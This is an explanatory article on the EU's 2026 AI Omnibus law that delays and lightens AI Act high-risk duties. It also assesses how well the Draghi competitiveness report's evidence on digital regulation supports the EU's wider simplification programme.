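# The Draghi competitiveness agenda and the EU's 2026 deal to simplify the AI Act

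## What is the May 2026 deal, and which law does it change?

The AI Omnibus is a European Union law that delays and lightens parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the two bodies that pass most EU laws, agreed on its content on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. In Brussels usage, an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws, and this one also makes smaller changes to EU rules on machinery and civil aviation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presents it as part of a wider effort to cut the burden of EU law on business. That effort followed a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy.

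### The AI Act and its tiers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and Council reached an informal agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. The Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. It covers AI systems, which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

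The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, which the European Commission divides into four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software for recruiters, must meet a long set of requirements before companies may sell them. A third group has transparency duties; for example, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Everything else, from spam filters to AI in video games, faces no rules under the Act. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU belong to this last group.

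General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, so they don't fit easily into these levels, which sort systems by use. The Act gives them their own rules. All providers have transparency and copyright duties, with some exceptions, and providers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Companies that break the law risk fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, with gentler treatment for small firms.

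### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The deal's largest change concerns high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, both set out in *Article 6* of the Act, and the amended text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III because the list covers hiring, whatever technique the software uses.

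A system on the list is exempt from the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A program that only converts scanned CVs into a common format could plausibly qualify. A system cannot qualify if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate such things as their performance at work. This normally rules out tools that rank applicants. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, and must still register the system.

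The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Here two conditions must both hold:

- The AI system is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one: a part that serves to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property.
- The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under its own safety law, a check that involves someone other than the manufacturer.

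The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second condition is less strict than it sounds, because some product laws let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance) instead of using an outside inspector. Parliament and Council made clear in the signed text of the deal, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that manufacturers keep this choice when they build high-risk AI into a product.

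Annex I has two sections. Products covered by a law in Section A must comply with the AI Act directly, as well as with that law. Products covered by a law in Section B, such as those in civil aviation, fall outside most of the AI Act, and matching requirements go into the sector's own rules instead. The deal moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B.

### What a high-risk provider must do

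Both routes lead to largely the same duties, and most of them fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer. Suppose a software company sells an applicant-ranking tool to a supermarket chain. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Summaries and texts of the Act from two law firms, Taylor Wessing and activeMind.legal, give the provider's main tasks:

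- run a continuous risk management process that identifies, documents and reduces the harm the tool could do;
- train and test the tool on data that are relevant, representative and of high quality;
- draw up technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the tool complies;
- keep a quality management system, the internal procedures by which the company makes sure it goes on complying;
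- put the tool through a conformity assessment, the formal demonstration that it meets the requirements, before selling it, then sign a declaration and affix the CE mark;
- register the tool in an EU database.

The tool must also keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and be accurate and secure. Once it is in use, the software company must monitor how it performs, and the supermarket chain must make sure people oversee it. Both must report serious incidents.

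Only biometric systems on the Annex III list may need an assessment by an outside body. The maker of the ranking tool therefore assesses its own work and answers for the result if an authority later disagrees. It needs clear guidance to do this, because an engineer cannot work out what to measure from a phrase like "high-quality data". The EU was counting on harmonised standards to supply that detail, but they came late, which is one of the official reasons for the deal.

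### The original timetable

An EU regulation can be in force long before companies have to do anything about it. The AI Act phased its duties in over three years, and the original wording of *Article 113, EU AI Act* fixed the dates:

- 2 February 2025: the bans, and a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use;
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the transparency duties and the duties for Annex III systems;
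- 2 August 2027: the duties for Annex I systems.

In November 2025, when the Commission proposed amending the Act, the bans and the rules for AI models already applied. The high-risk duties, the part of the Act that businesses have complained about most, did not apply then and still do not, so any estimate of their cost is a forecast.

### How a provisional agreement becomes law

The Commission proposes EU laws but cannot pass them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, laws are passed jointly by the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. (The European Council, where the heads of those governments meet, is a separate body that sets priorities and does not legislate.) As the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains, Parliament and the Council can each amend a proposal over up to three readings,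 and it becomes law only if both approve an identical text.

The Parliament and the Council rarely need three readings, because they first negotiate in trilogues, closed meetings where their representatives and the Commission's look for a compromise. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, yet *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) reports 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when 86 per cent of proposals passed at first reading.

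A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement, a compromise text with no legal force until Parliament and the Council formally approve it. In Parliament, the committee in charge votes once on the whole text, and then the full chamber votes. Members may still table amendments at that point, but if one passes, Parliament has to negotiate with the Council again, so in practice members accept or reject the deal as it stands. EU judges have called trilogues a decisive phase of lawmaking for this reason, and have also remarked on how little the public can see of them.

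The AI Omnibus followed this path:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it: 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal |
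| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

By June little remained in dispute. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels had approved the agreement on 13 May, as Agence Europe reported in *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The Council adopted the law at a meeting of employment, social, health and consumer ministers in Luxembourg, according to its *Voting result* (2026). In Parliament, just under two-thirds of those voting were in favour, and three times as many abstained as voted against. Parliament stressed in its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), that the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach remained in place.

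The whole process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself. The EU hurried because the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and standards and many national authorities were not ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduced a statement in which Parliament and Council said they meant to finish before that date, and they did so with six days to spare.

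### What the deal does, and why Draghi comes into it

The AI Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also reduces some paperwork, mainly for smaller companies, puts more systems under the AI Office's supervision, and bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties keep their original dates, so the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the law for a general pause.

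On the day of the agreement, the European Commission, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), described its proposal as "part of the EU's simplification agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, said the deal would make innovation easier without lowering safety standards. The Council of the EU's press release on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the simplification agenda to a call by EU leaders in October 2024 to act on two reports, one by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and the other by Draghi.

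The law's opening recitals, where Parliament and Council set out their legal reasons for it, are more modest. They cite late standards, national authorities that governments were slow to set up, and a compliance burden that turned out heavier than expected. One can accept these as reasons to fix the timetable and still doubt that the fix will do much for European growth, which was Draghi's concern when he counted EU technology rules among the things holding innovative companies back. The ban on sexual deepfakes, whatever its merits, does not simplify anything. The Commission's description therefore needs to be checked against what Draghi recommended and what the law changes, to see how far the deal carries out his agenda.

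## What did the Draghi report say about EU digital rules, and how good is its evidence?

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Mario Draghi to report on how the EU could stay competitive. *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), better known as the Draghi report, came out a year later. Part A sets out a strategy, and Part B covers ten sectors and five broader areas of policy. The Commission ordered the report and has built on it since, but calls it Draghi's "personal vision", and the French edition, *L'avenir de la compétitivité européenne* (2024), carries a notice that it does not state the Commission's official position. Draghi had help with the nearly 400 pages, which two "(invisible)" teams in Brussels and Rome drafted, according to *The EU according to Draghi* (2024), a comment from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

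Digital rules take up a small share of those pages, and Draghi's complaint about them is one step in a longer argument about growth.

### A productivity gap that is mostly about technology

Draghi starts from the fact that the EU economy has grown more slowly than the American one for two decades. How far it has fallen behind depends on the measure. At constant 2015 prices, the gap in total output widened from slightly more than 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. Adjusted for what money buys in each place, the 2023 gap was 12 per cent. The gap in output per person, adjusted the same way, has widened much less, from 31 per cent in 2002 to 34 per cent now. Draghi concedes in a footnote that the figure for any one year is only indicative.

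Draghi attributes about 70 per cent of the EU's gap with the US in GDP per person to lower productivity. According to Part A, European labour productivity rose from 22 per cent of the US level in 1945 to 95 per cent in 1995, then fell back below 80 per cent. Ageing makes this more pressing, because by 2040 the EU's workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year. If productivity keeps growing at its recent 0.7 per cent a year, the economy will be no larger in 2050 than today.

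Most of the divergence comes from technology. Outside computers, electronics, and information and communication services, productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year in the US between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.6 per cent in the ten EU countries with suitable data. Draghi regards that difference as close to zero, because the EU as a whole did better than those ten. He adds that the calculation may understate the role of technology, since American banks and professional firms also grew more productive by using it. He fears the pattern will repeat with AI, because US companies receive 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent.

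Draghi argues that this happens because new companies in Europe rarely grow large enough to displace old ones. In the US, car and drug makers led corporate research spending twenty years ago, and digital companies lead it now. In Europe, car makers still lead. European universities and research institutes patent many inventions, but only about a third of them reach commercial use. EU governments spend roughly as much on research as the US does as a share of GDP, but only a tenth of the money is spent at EU level, so little of it can back large, risky projects. The EU's main fund for radically new technologies had €256 million in 2024, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, had $4.1 billion.

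A company that survives this stage has to expand across 27 national markets and find investors. Funds in the EU raise 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 per cent for US funds. Draghi thinks this shortage is partly a result of fragmented markets, because a company with poor prospects of growing across borders seeks less funding. He also lists too few science and engineering graduates, and electricity prices two to three times American levels, as obstacles.

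### Where regulation comes in

In his foreword, Draghi writes that innovative companies are "hindered at every stage by inconsistent and restrictive regulations". These are two different problems. More uniform EU law would fix inconsistency, which arises when member states write or enforce rules differently. It would not fix restrictive rules, which forbid or burden something everywhere and would have to be loosened. Much of the later argument about simplification fails to distinguish the two problems.

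Draghi leans towards blaming inconsistent rules more than strict ones. Part A gives five ways in which regulation holds back technology companies, and three of them concern differences between countries: separate national procedures for protecting inventions, differing requirements and regulators that make it costly to open subsidiaries abroad, and national procurement rules that cloud providers must meet one by one. The other two concern strictness. Draghi argues that many EU laws are precautionary, meaning that they restrict what companies do in order to prevent harms that may never occur. His example is the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that some leading models had already passed. He also blames limits on storing and processing data, which raise costs and make it hard to assemble the large data sets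 needed to train AI. He thinks the combined result favours big companies, often from outside the EU, because only they can afford to comply.

In Part B's discussion of cloud computing, AI and quantum computing, Draghi names three weaknesses to fix urgently: capital, skills, and access to a large single market. He links two of these to regulation. On capital, he argues that the EU's prudential rules, which are meant to keep banks and insurers sound, limit the money available for innovation. On the single market, he blames "diverging regulations across Member States". Regulation is therefore only part of his diagnosis, and he criticises digital rules more for being inconsistent than for being strict.

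Draghi commends the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, but objects to their complexity and to the risk that they overlap or conflict. He writes that the EU faces an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, yet in the same sentence he asks for the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the trade-off is unavoidable, lighter rules would reduce someone's protection, and he does not say whose.

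### What he asked for

The proposals that bear on digital rules are scattered over both parts. The main ones are these:

- **GDPR and AI Act.** The EU should simplify the GDPR, above all for SMEs, make national authorities apply it in the same way, and remove its overlaps with the AI Act. It should also review its main AI laws quickly and regularly, for example every three years.
- **Testing.** Governments should align their regulatory sandboxes, the schemes in which companies try out new products under an authority's supervision.
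- **Smaller companies.** The Commission should carry out the 25 per cent cut in reporting duties that it had already announced and go up to 50 per cent for SMEs. It should extend relief to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category.
- **A vice-president for simplification.** Before proposing anything new, each incoming Commission should spend at least six months testing existing law sector by sector. One of its vice-presidents would then coordinate the work of merging and pruning it.
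- **One method for costing laws.** The Commission, Parliament and Council should all use it, and national governments should use it too when they turn EU law into their own.

The GDPR proposal responds to a complaint that the rules vary between member states. Although the GDPR is a regulation and applies directly across the EU, it lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas. A child can consent to data processing at 13 in Denmark but not until 16 in Germany, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. All this gives companies more to check without making the law stricter in any useful sense. Governments have still defended the differences, and in December 2023 their justice and home affairs ministers resisted further harmonisation.

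Draghi documents the problem behind the costing proposal well. The Commission has a method for estimating the burden of a law but applies it unevenly, while Parliament and the Council have no method for their amendments, which can be large. Only 54 per cent of the Commission's impact assessments in 2020, and 45 per cent in 2021, covered small companies in any depth. For small mid-caps, the Commission had neither an agreed definition nor ready statistics.

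These proposals would cost less than the rest of Draghi's programme. He also wants annual investment to rise by around 5 per cent of GDP, the EU's research budget to double to €200 billion over seven years, and the EU to borrow jointly on a regular basis. He called for a pause to the AI Act's high-risk duties later, in September 2025.

### Thirteen thousand acts

The report's most widely repeated figure compares how much law the EU and the US make. Draghi writes that the EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US enacted around 3,500 pieces of legislation and passed around 2,000 resolutions at federal level. He uses the comparison to argue that the flow of new rules makes the EU a harder place to do business.

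The EU number comes from the statistics page of EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the American one comes from GovTrack, a website that tracks bills through Congress. A footnote in Part B breaks down the EU total by type, which changes how to interpret it.

| Type of EU act, 2019–2024 | Number | Nearest US equivalent | In the US count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws under the ordinary legislative procedure | 515 | Acts of Congress | Yes |
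| Other legislative acts | 2,431 | Acts of Congress, loosely | Yes |
| Delegated acts | 954 | Rules made by federal agencies | No |
| Implementing acts | 5,713 | Rules made by federal agencies | No |
| Other acts | 3,442 | No clear equivalent | Partly, at most |

The AI Act is in the first row, with 514 others. Half of the total, by contrast, consists of delegated and implementing acts. The Commission adopts most of these under powers given to it by an existing law, to fill in technical detail or apply the law to particular cases. American agencies do the same work through federal regulations, which a count of what Congress passes leaves out.

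A fairer comparison would therefore set the first two rows, 2,946 acts, against the 3,500 pieces of US legislation. On that basis, the EU passed fewer laws than Congress. This comparison also proves little, because it counts a hundred-page law the same as a one-page law, and both numbers exclude laws passed by EU member states and US states. Many congressional resolutions only express an opinion and don't bind companies.

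Draghi acknowledges in Part A that different legal systems "obscure" direct comparison, and in Part B that they prevent it, but he gives the numbers both times. They show that the EU's institutions produce a great many legal acts, but not that the EU regulates more than twice as much as the US, which is how a hurried reader will interpret them.

Dansk Industri, the Danish business federation, found that the number of regulations applying in Denmark rose by 63 per cent between 2001 and 2023. This figure is less famous but better suited to Draghi's point, because it tracks one country over time. However, it comes from a lobby group and doesn't separate EU law from national law.

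### A hundred laws and 270 regulators

In a single sentence of Part A, Draghi writes that the EU has around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He offers both figures as evidence that the EU's attitude to technology companies hampers innovation.

The figure of a hundred laws comes from a 2024 factsheet by Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels. The list is useful because a company with a new digital product has to find out which of the laws apply to it. But some of the laws replaced 27 sets of national rules with one, which made selling across borders simpler, and a list doesn't show which laws did this and which only added duties.

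The figure of 270 regulators has less to do with the AI Act than the sentence suggests. It appears in Part B in a passage on telecoms, where Draghi complains that operators face different national rules on cybersecurity, emergency services and intercepting calls for the police. His source is a study by the consultancy Cullen International that was still forthcoming when he cited it, so nobody could then check what it counted as a regulator. The figure averages ten for each of the 27 member states, which does not sound excessive for a country's telecoms, data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities together. It supports merging regulators or making them cooperate, as Draghi proposes, but has no bearing on whether the rules they enforce are too strict.

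### Forty departed unicorns

A unicorn is a start-up that investors come to value at more than $1 billion. Of the 147 founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the US. That is 27 per cent, which Draghi's foreword rounds to "close to 30%". He takes the figures from a 2022 study by Testa, Compano, Correia and Rückert, which the EU's publications office issued.

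This is better evidence than a count of laws, because it records what companies did. The moves also matter economically, because later hiring, share listings and the founders' next investments tend to follow a headquarters. Still, 107 companies stayed, and we can't tell from a headquarters move where a company's engineers work.

The weak point is that the figure does not show why the companies left. Draghi's explanation is that a young company finds more capital and one large market in the US, so it can become profitable sooner. That is plausible, but it concerns finance and market fragmentation. The AI Act's duties cannot have driven any of the 40 away, because the Act entered into force two years after the study came out. The GDPR could have influenced some of the later moves. But a company that moves to California and still sells to people in the EU must obey the GDPR when it handles their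 data, so moving is a poor way to escape European rules.

### Surveys and compliance bills

Draghi relies heavily on company surveys to show how much regulation burdens business in general. In the European Investment Bank's survey for 2023, 61 per cent of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment. Draghi also reports that 55 per cent of SMEs named regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge, but he credits different surveys for this figure in the two parts of the report.

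Companies know their own paperwork, so these answers deserve some weight. But few managers would say in a survey that they want more rules, so the ranking of obstacles is more informative than the percentage. Start-ups, the group that matters most to Draghi's argument, ranked access to finance first and regulation second. Mid-caps ranked regulation third, behind finding staff and disrupted supply chains. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) cites the next year's edition of the bank's survey, in which 44 per cent of companies named uncertainty as a major obstacle and 32 per cent named regulation. The drop from 61 to 32 per cent probably reflects the fact that the later figure counts only major obstacles, more than any change in companies' views.

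Draghi also points to the World Bank's *Doing Business* index for 2020, which ranked the US sixth. The EU would have ranked thirty-ninth if it were a single country. The American lead came from construction permits, property registration and paying taxes, none of which has much to do with digital law. The World Bank dropped the index in 2021 after it found irregularities in the data for several countries.

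The weakest figures in the report are Draghi's estimates of the cost of complying with the GDPR, which are up to €500,000 for an SME and up to €10 million for a large organisation. Both are maximums, so they don't show what a typical company spends. The higher one traces back to a PwC survey in which 68 per cent of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million, so it is the top of a range of intended spending, given in pounds rather than euros. A footnote gives more moderate estimates of about €1.3 million for a large company to reach compliance and €1.1 million a year to maintain it, but these date from 2017, before the law applied. Bruegel later repeated the two maximums, citing Draghi, and called them annual costs, although his footnote gives no basis for that.

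### Does the GDPR make data 20 per cent dearer?

In a speech in September 2025, a year after the report, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20 per cent compared with their US peers, and he used this figure to argue for radically simplifying the law. Unlike most of the numbers above, it is based on serious economic research.

The source is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues that the report had already cited. They used seven years of records from a large global cloud-computing provider, which showed how much data its business customers stored and how much computing they bought. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared EU companies with similar US companies before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. This design assumes that the two groups would have followed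 parallel trends without the law. EU companies stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing than the US comparison implied.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the 20 per cent figure with a model rather than observing a price rise. In the model, a company combines data with computing to produce useful information. They calculated how much more expensive data would have to become for a company to cut back as the European ones did, and got about 20 per cent on average. Draghi's footnote gives 24 per cent for software companies and 18 per cent for manufacturing and services.

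This is good evidence that the GDPR caused a large change in what companies do, but it has three limits when used in an argument about growth. The sample includes only one provider's cloud customers, and companies that keep data on their own machines may have behaved differently. Data is also only one input, so a 20 per cent rise in its cost raises most companies' total costs by far less. Finally, the study measures what companies gave up but not what anyone gained, such as fewer leaks or less unwanted tracking.

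Bruegel's more basic objection is that it makes little sense to treat lower data storage by EU companies as proof of inefficiency. The GDPR obliges companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. This rule is bound to make data scarcer and more expensive, so if EU companies store less than American ones, the law is doing part of what legislators wanted. Draghi's report does treat the difference as inefficiency, attributing the whole fall in storage and processing to "compliance costs", although some of it must be data that companies were never supposed to keep.

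The objection doesn't refute the 20 per cent figure, because a European AI company competing with an American one bears the cost even if legislators chose it. But it does mean that simplification can remove only the part that comes from duplicated paperwork and dealing with authorities that disagree. To remove the rest, the EU would have to accept less privacy. No one has yet worked out how large each part is.

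Other research on the GDPR has produced mixed findings. Among the studies Bruegel cites, Aridor and colleagues found that when users had to opt in to tracking, a large online travel intermediary could no longer track 12.5 per cent of the consumers it had been following, though the data on those who agreed became more valuable and made up some of the loss. Peukert and colleagues found that the market for web technology services became more concentrated after the GDPR, which supports Draghi's view that heavy fixed costs favour big firms. By contrast, Martin and colleagues found that the law steered start-ups towards software that protects privacy, so some innovation changed direction instead of disappearing. Lefouili and colleagues showed that privacy rules can encourage innovation if enough customers buy more once they feel their privacy is protected.

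Together, these studies are strong evidence that the GDPR has costs, especially for small firms and businesses that depend on data. None of them shows how much of the EU's gap with the US the GDPR explains.

### The case that regulation is not the main cause

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that four differences explain more of America's technology lead over Europe than the common explanation, its lighter regulation. Europe has no truly integrated digital market, and its capital markets are shallow and divided. Its bankruptcy laws and attitudes to failure punish founders whose companies collapse, which discourages risk-taking. The US has also been far better at attracting talented immigrants, who founded or helped to build many of its leading technology companies. Repealing the EU's digital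 laws would not change any of these differences.

The dates support her. Draghi says European productivity began to fall behind in the mid-1990s because Europe failed to exploit the internet. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, its two big laws on online platforms in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, so these laws can't have caused the gap to open. This argument has limits, because the EU had privacy rules before the GDPR, and Bruegel cites 2011 work by Goldfarb and Tucker among its evidence that such rules can cut profits. But nobody has made a convincing case that those older rules kept a European Google from emerging.

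Bradford and Draghi agree on more than the politics around them suggests. Both want a single market that works, integrated capital markets, more uniform insolvency law and a special visa for technology workers. They disagree about how much digital rules add to Europe's technology lag. Her argument is a historical and legal comparison, which can show that other causes are enough to explain the lag but doesn't measure how much regulation contributes. It is also stronger about the past than about AI, because the EU had few rules aimed at the large internet companies when they were growing, whereas an AI company founded today faces the AI Act from its first product.

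Bruegel reaches a similar view on economic grounds. It calls EU regulation only one potential contributor to Europe's problems and "probably not the most important", because most compliance costs come from national laws and companies do not rank regulation as the main obstacle to investment. These reasons appear in a short endnote and should count more as a well-informed judgement than as a finding.

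Bruegel's paper mainly contributes a distinction between two effects of changing a rule. An efficiency effect makes society better off overall, as when one form replaces two that collected the same information. A distributive effect moves value from one group to another, as when companies gain the right to use data that people could previously withhold. Bruegel accuses the Commission of presenting nearly everything as an efficiency effect. Bruegel checked the impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. It argues that the Commission is now making the same mistake in reverse by promising that looser rules will increase competitiveness with no loss of protection.

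On this view, part of the gap with the US may be a choice. Surveys find that Germans value digital privacy more than Americans do, and a society with those preferences might reasonably accept somewhat lower output. The argument is fair, but the model behind it is an illustration with no estimates, and people surveyed about privacy aren't told how much output they would give up for it. Bruegel also criticizes the existing rules. It thinks that uneven enforcement of the GDPR wastes money and that some of the AI Act's requirements may be unnecessary, such as the duty to make high-risk systems accurate, since developers already compete on accuracy. That is not a strong example, because the customer for a tool that ranks job applicants is the employer, who may never notice the good candidates it wrongly rejects.

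The Draghi report cites a 2014 estimate by an expert group under Edmund Stoiber, a former premier of Bavaria, that the administrative burden of EU law was €150 billion a year, or 1.3 per cent of GDP. It also cites a Commission economist's 2019 estimate that the remaining barriers to trade between member states cost around 10 per cent of potential GDP. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the first is old and leaves out products that companies never launched, and some of the trade barriers are themselves national regulations. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Draghi was right to spend more of his report on markets and finance than on administrative burden.

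### What this leaves for the AI Act

Draghi published his report a month after the AI Act entered into force, when the duties for high-risk systems were two to three years away. No one could measure their effect on growth then, and no one can yet, because the duties have been postponed. Draghi accordingly writes of a "risk" that uncertainty and overlapping rules will shut European companies out of early AI innovation. Companies can react to a law before it binds them, by preparing for it or by holding back a product, but these reactions are very hard to separate from everything else that affects investment in AI.

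The closest thing to a measurement comes from experiments on similar requirements. In another study that Bruegel cites, von Zahn and colleagues removed gender bias from AI models that predict what online shoppers will do, and found that this raised financial costs by 8 to 10 per cent. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and reduce bias, so some may face a similar cost. Simpler forms will not remove that cost, because it comes from treating people equally. But online shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the result could be quite different for a hiring tool or a credit score.

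Draghi's evidence is strongest on inconsistency. It supports making national authorities apply the GDPR in the same way, and it gives fair support to lighter procedures for small companies, on which fixed costs weigh most. It most strongly supports a single method for estimating the cost of laws, because Draghi had to count acts and regulators without one. He gives a plausible mechanism by which lighter duties under the AI Act would raise European growth, but he does not estimate the effect.

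## How did the report turn into a programme to simplify EU digital law?

The Commission was promising simpler rules before Draghi published his report. In 2023 it said it would cut companies' reporting duties by a quarter. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as Commission president, issued political guidelines for 2024 to 2029. According to the Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report*, they called for a "simpler and faster Europe".

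Draghi's report came out two months later, so it cannot have started the simplification drive, but it gave the drive an economic argument and a famous name. It also singled out digital law as part of the problem. In the foreword to the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), von der Leyen wrote that the agenda had gained momentum since the reports by Draghi and Letta.

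### From guidelines to bills

In September 2024, about a week after Draghi presented his report, von der Leyen sent each future commissioner a mission letter with instructions for the job. Every commissioner must now submit a yearly report to Parliament and the Council on simplifying law, helping others apply it, and enforcing it. Even Marta Kos, who handles the admission of new member states, filed one for January to July 2025. Draghi had wanted a vice-president to lead the work, but von der Leyen gave it to Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, who does not hold that rank.

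On 29 January 2025, the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for acting on Draghi's report. The plan adopts his three main aims: to catch up in innovation, to cut carbon emissions without losing industry, and to depend less on other countries. It adds five "horizontal enablers", conditions that should help every sector. Simplification is one of them, alongside a better single market, finance, skills, and closer coordination between EU and national policy.

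In a draft from the same month, the European Commission wrote that the EU often concentrates on making new laws when it could get better results by applying the existing ones. It proposed working more closely with member states, helping their administrations, holding "implementation dialogues" with the people affected, and enforcing laws faster. The commissioners started holding dialogues, but the drive has mainly produced more legislation.

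The new Commission published the first omnibus bills on 26 February 2025, less than three months after taking office. It kept Draghi's idea of testing existing law but did not wait the six months he had recommended.

### What counts as a burden

The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all companies and at least 35 per cent for SMEs. That means cutting recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion a year by the end of its term in 2029. Draghi had suggested a cut of up to 50 per cent for SMEs, but only in reporting duties.

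An administrative cost is what a company spends on giving information to authorities or the public, or on keeping it ready for them. It covers forms, reports, records, labels and registrations, but not changes to a product or to the way the company works. For a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, describing its bias tests in a technical file is an administrative cost, but running the tests and repairing the tool are not.

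The usual way to estimate these costs is the standard cost model, which multiplies the cost of doing a task once by the number of times companies do it. Suppose 5,000 companies each spend 20 hours a year on a report, at €40 an hour. The report costs them €4 million a year, and a change that halves the time saves €2 million. The hours are often rough estimates, and the model leaves out the value of the information, so a report that nobody reads and one that exposes a dangerous product count as the same burden if they take equally long to write.

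Under the model, abolishing the imaginary report would save companies €4 million every year, while postponing it by a year would save them €4 million only once. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties therefore contributes little to a target that counts recurring costs.

The target of cutting recurring costs by 25 per cent, or €37.5 billion a year, implies a total of about €150 billion a year, the same amount the Stoiber group estimated in 2014. According to Eunews, Dombrovskis told Parliament that the 12 omnibuses and other simplification proposals presented by mid-2026 would save companies more than €18 billion a year. That is just under half the target.

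The largest savings in the total come from rules outside digital law. The European Commission's *Progress on simplification* (2025) put the savings from simpler sustainability rules at €4.5 billion. It added €1.2 billion from changes to the EU's carbon border levy, which free about 90 per cent of importers from its obligations. The Commission expects farmers to save up to €1.6 billion a year from simpler subsidy rules.

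These are forecasts, and they count what the Commission has proposed, whether or not it has become law. Parliament and the Council have since rewritten several of the bills and, as Draghi pointed out, neither has a method for costing its own amendments. The Commission has also kept proposing new technology laws, including a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, so a company could benefit from an omnibus and still end up with more paperwork overall.

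### The omnibus bills

By mid-2026 the Commission had presented ten numbered omnibus packages and two further omnibuses, on taxation and energy products. The table follows the numbering in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus simplification legislative packages* (2026), a progress report from June. The Commission's *Prosperity and competitiveness* tracker lists the fourth package as the third. Information on later steps comes from the Council's *Timeline*. The table shows each package's status at the end of June 2026, except for the digital package.

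| Omnibus | Subject | Date of proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sustainability reporting, checks on supply chains, carbon border levy | 26 February 2025 | Adopted in stages, the last in February 2026 |
| II | InvestEU, an EU investment programme | 26 February 2025 | Adopted December 2025 |
| III | Farm subsidies | 14 May 2025 | Adopted December 2025 |
| IV | Small mid-caps, digital paperwork, technical specifications, batteries | 21 May 2025 | Battery delay adopted July 2025; provisional deal on the rest, June 2026 |
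| V | Defence | 17 June 2025 | Provisional deal, June 2026 |
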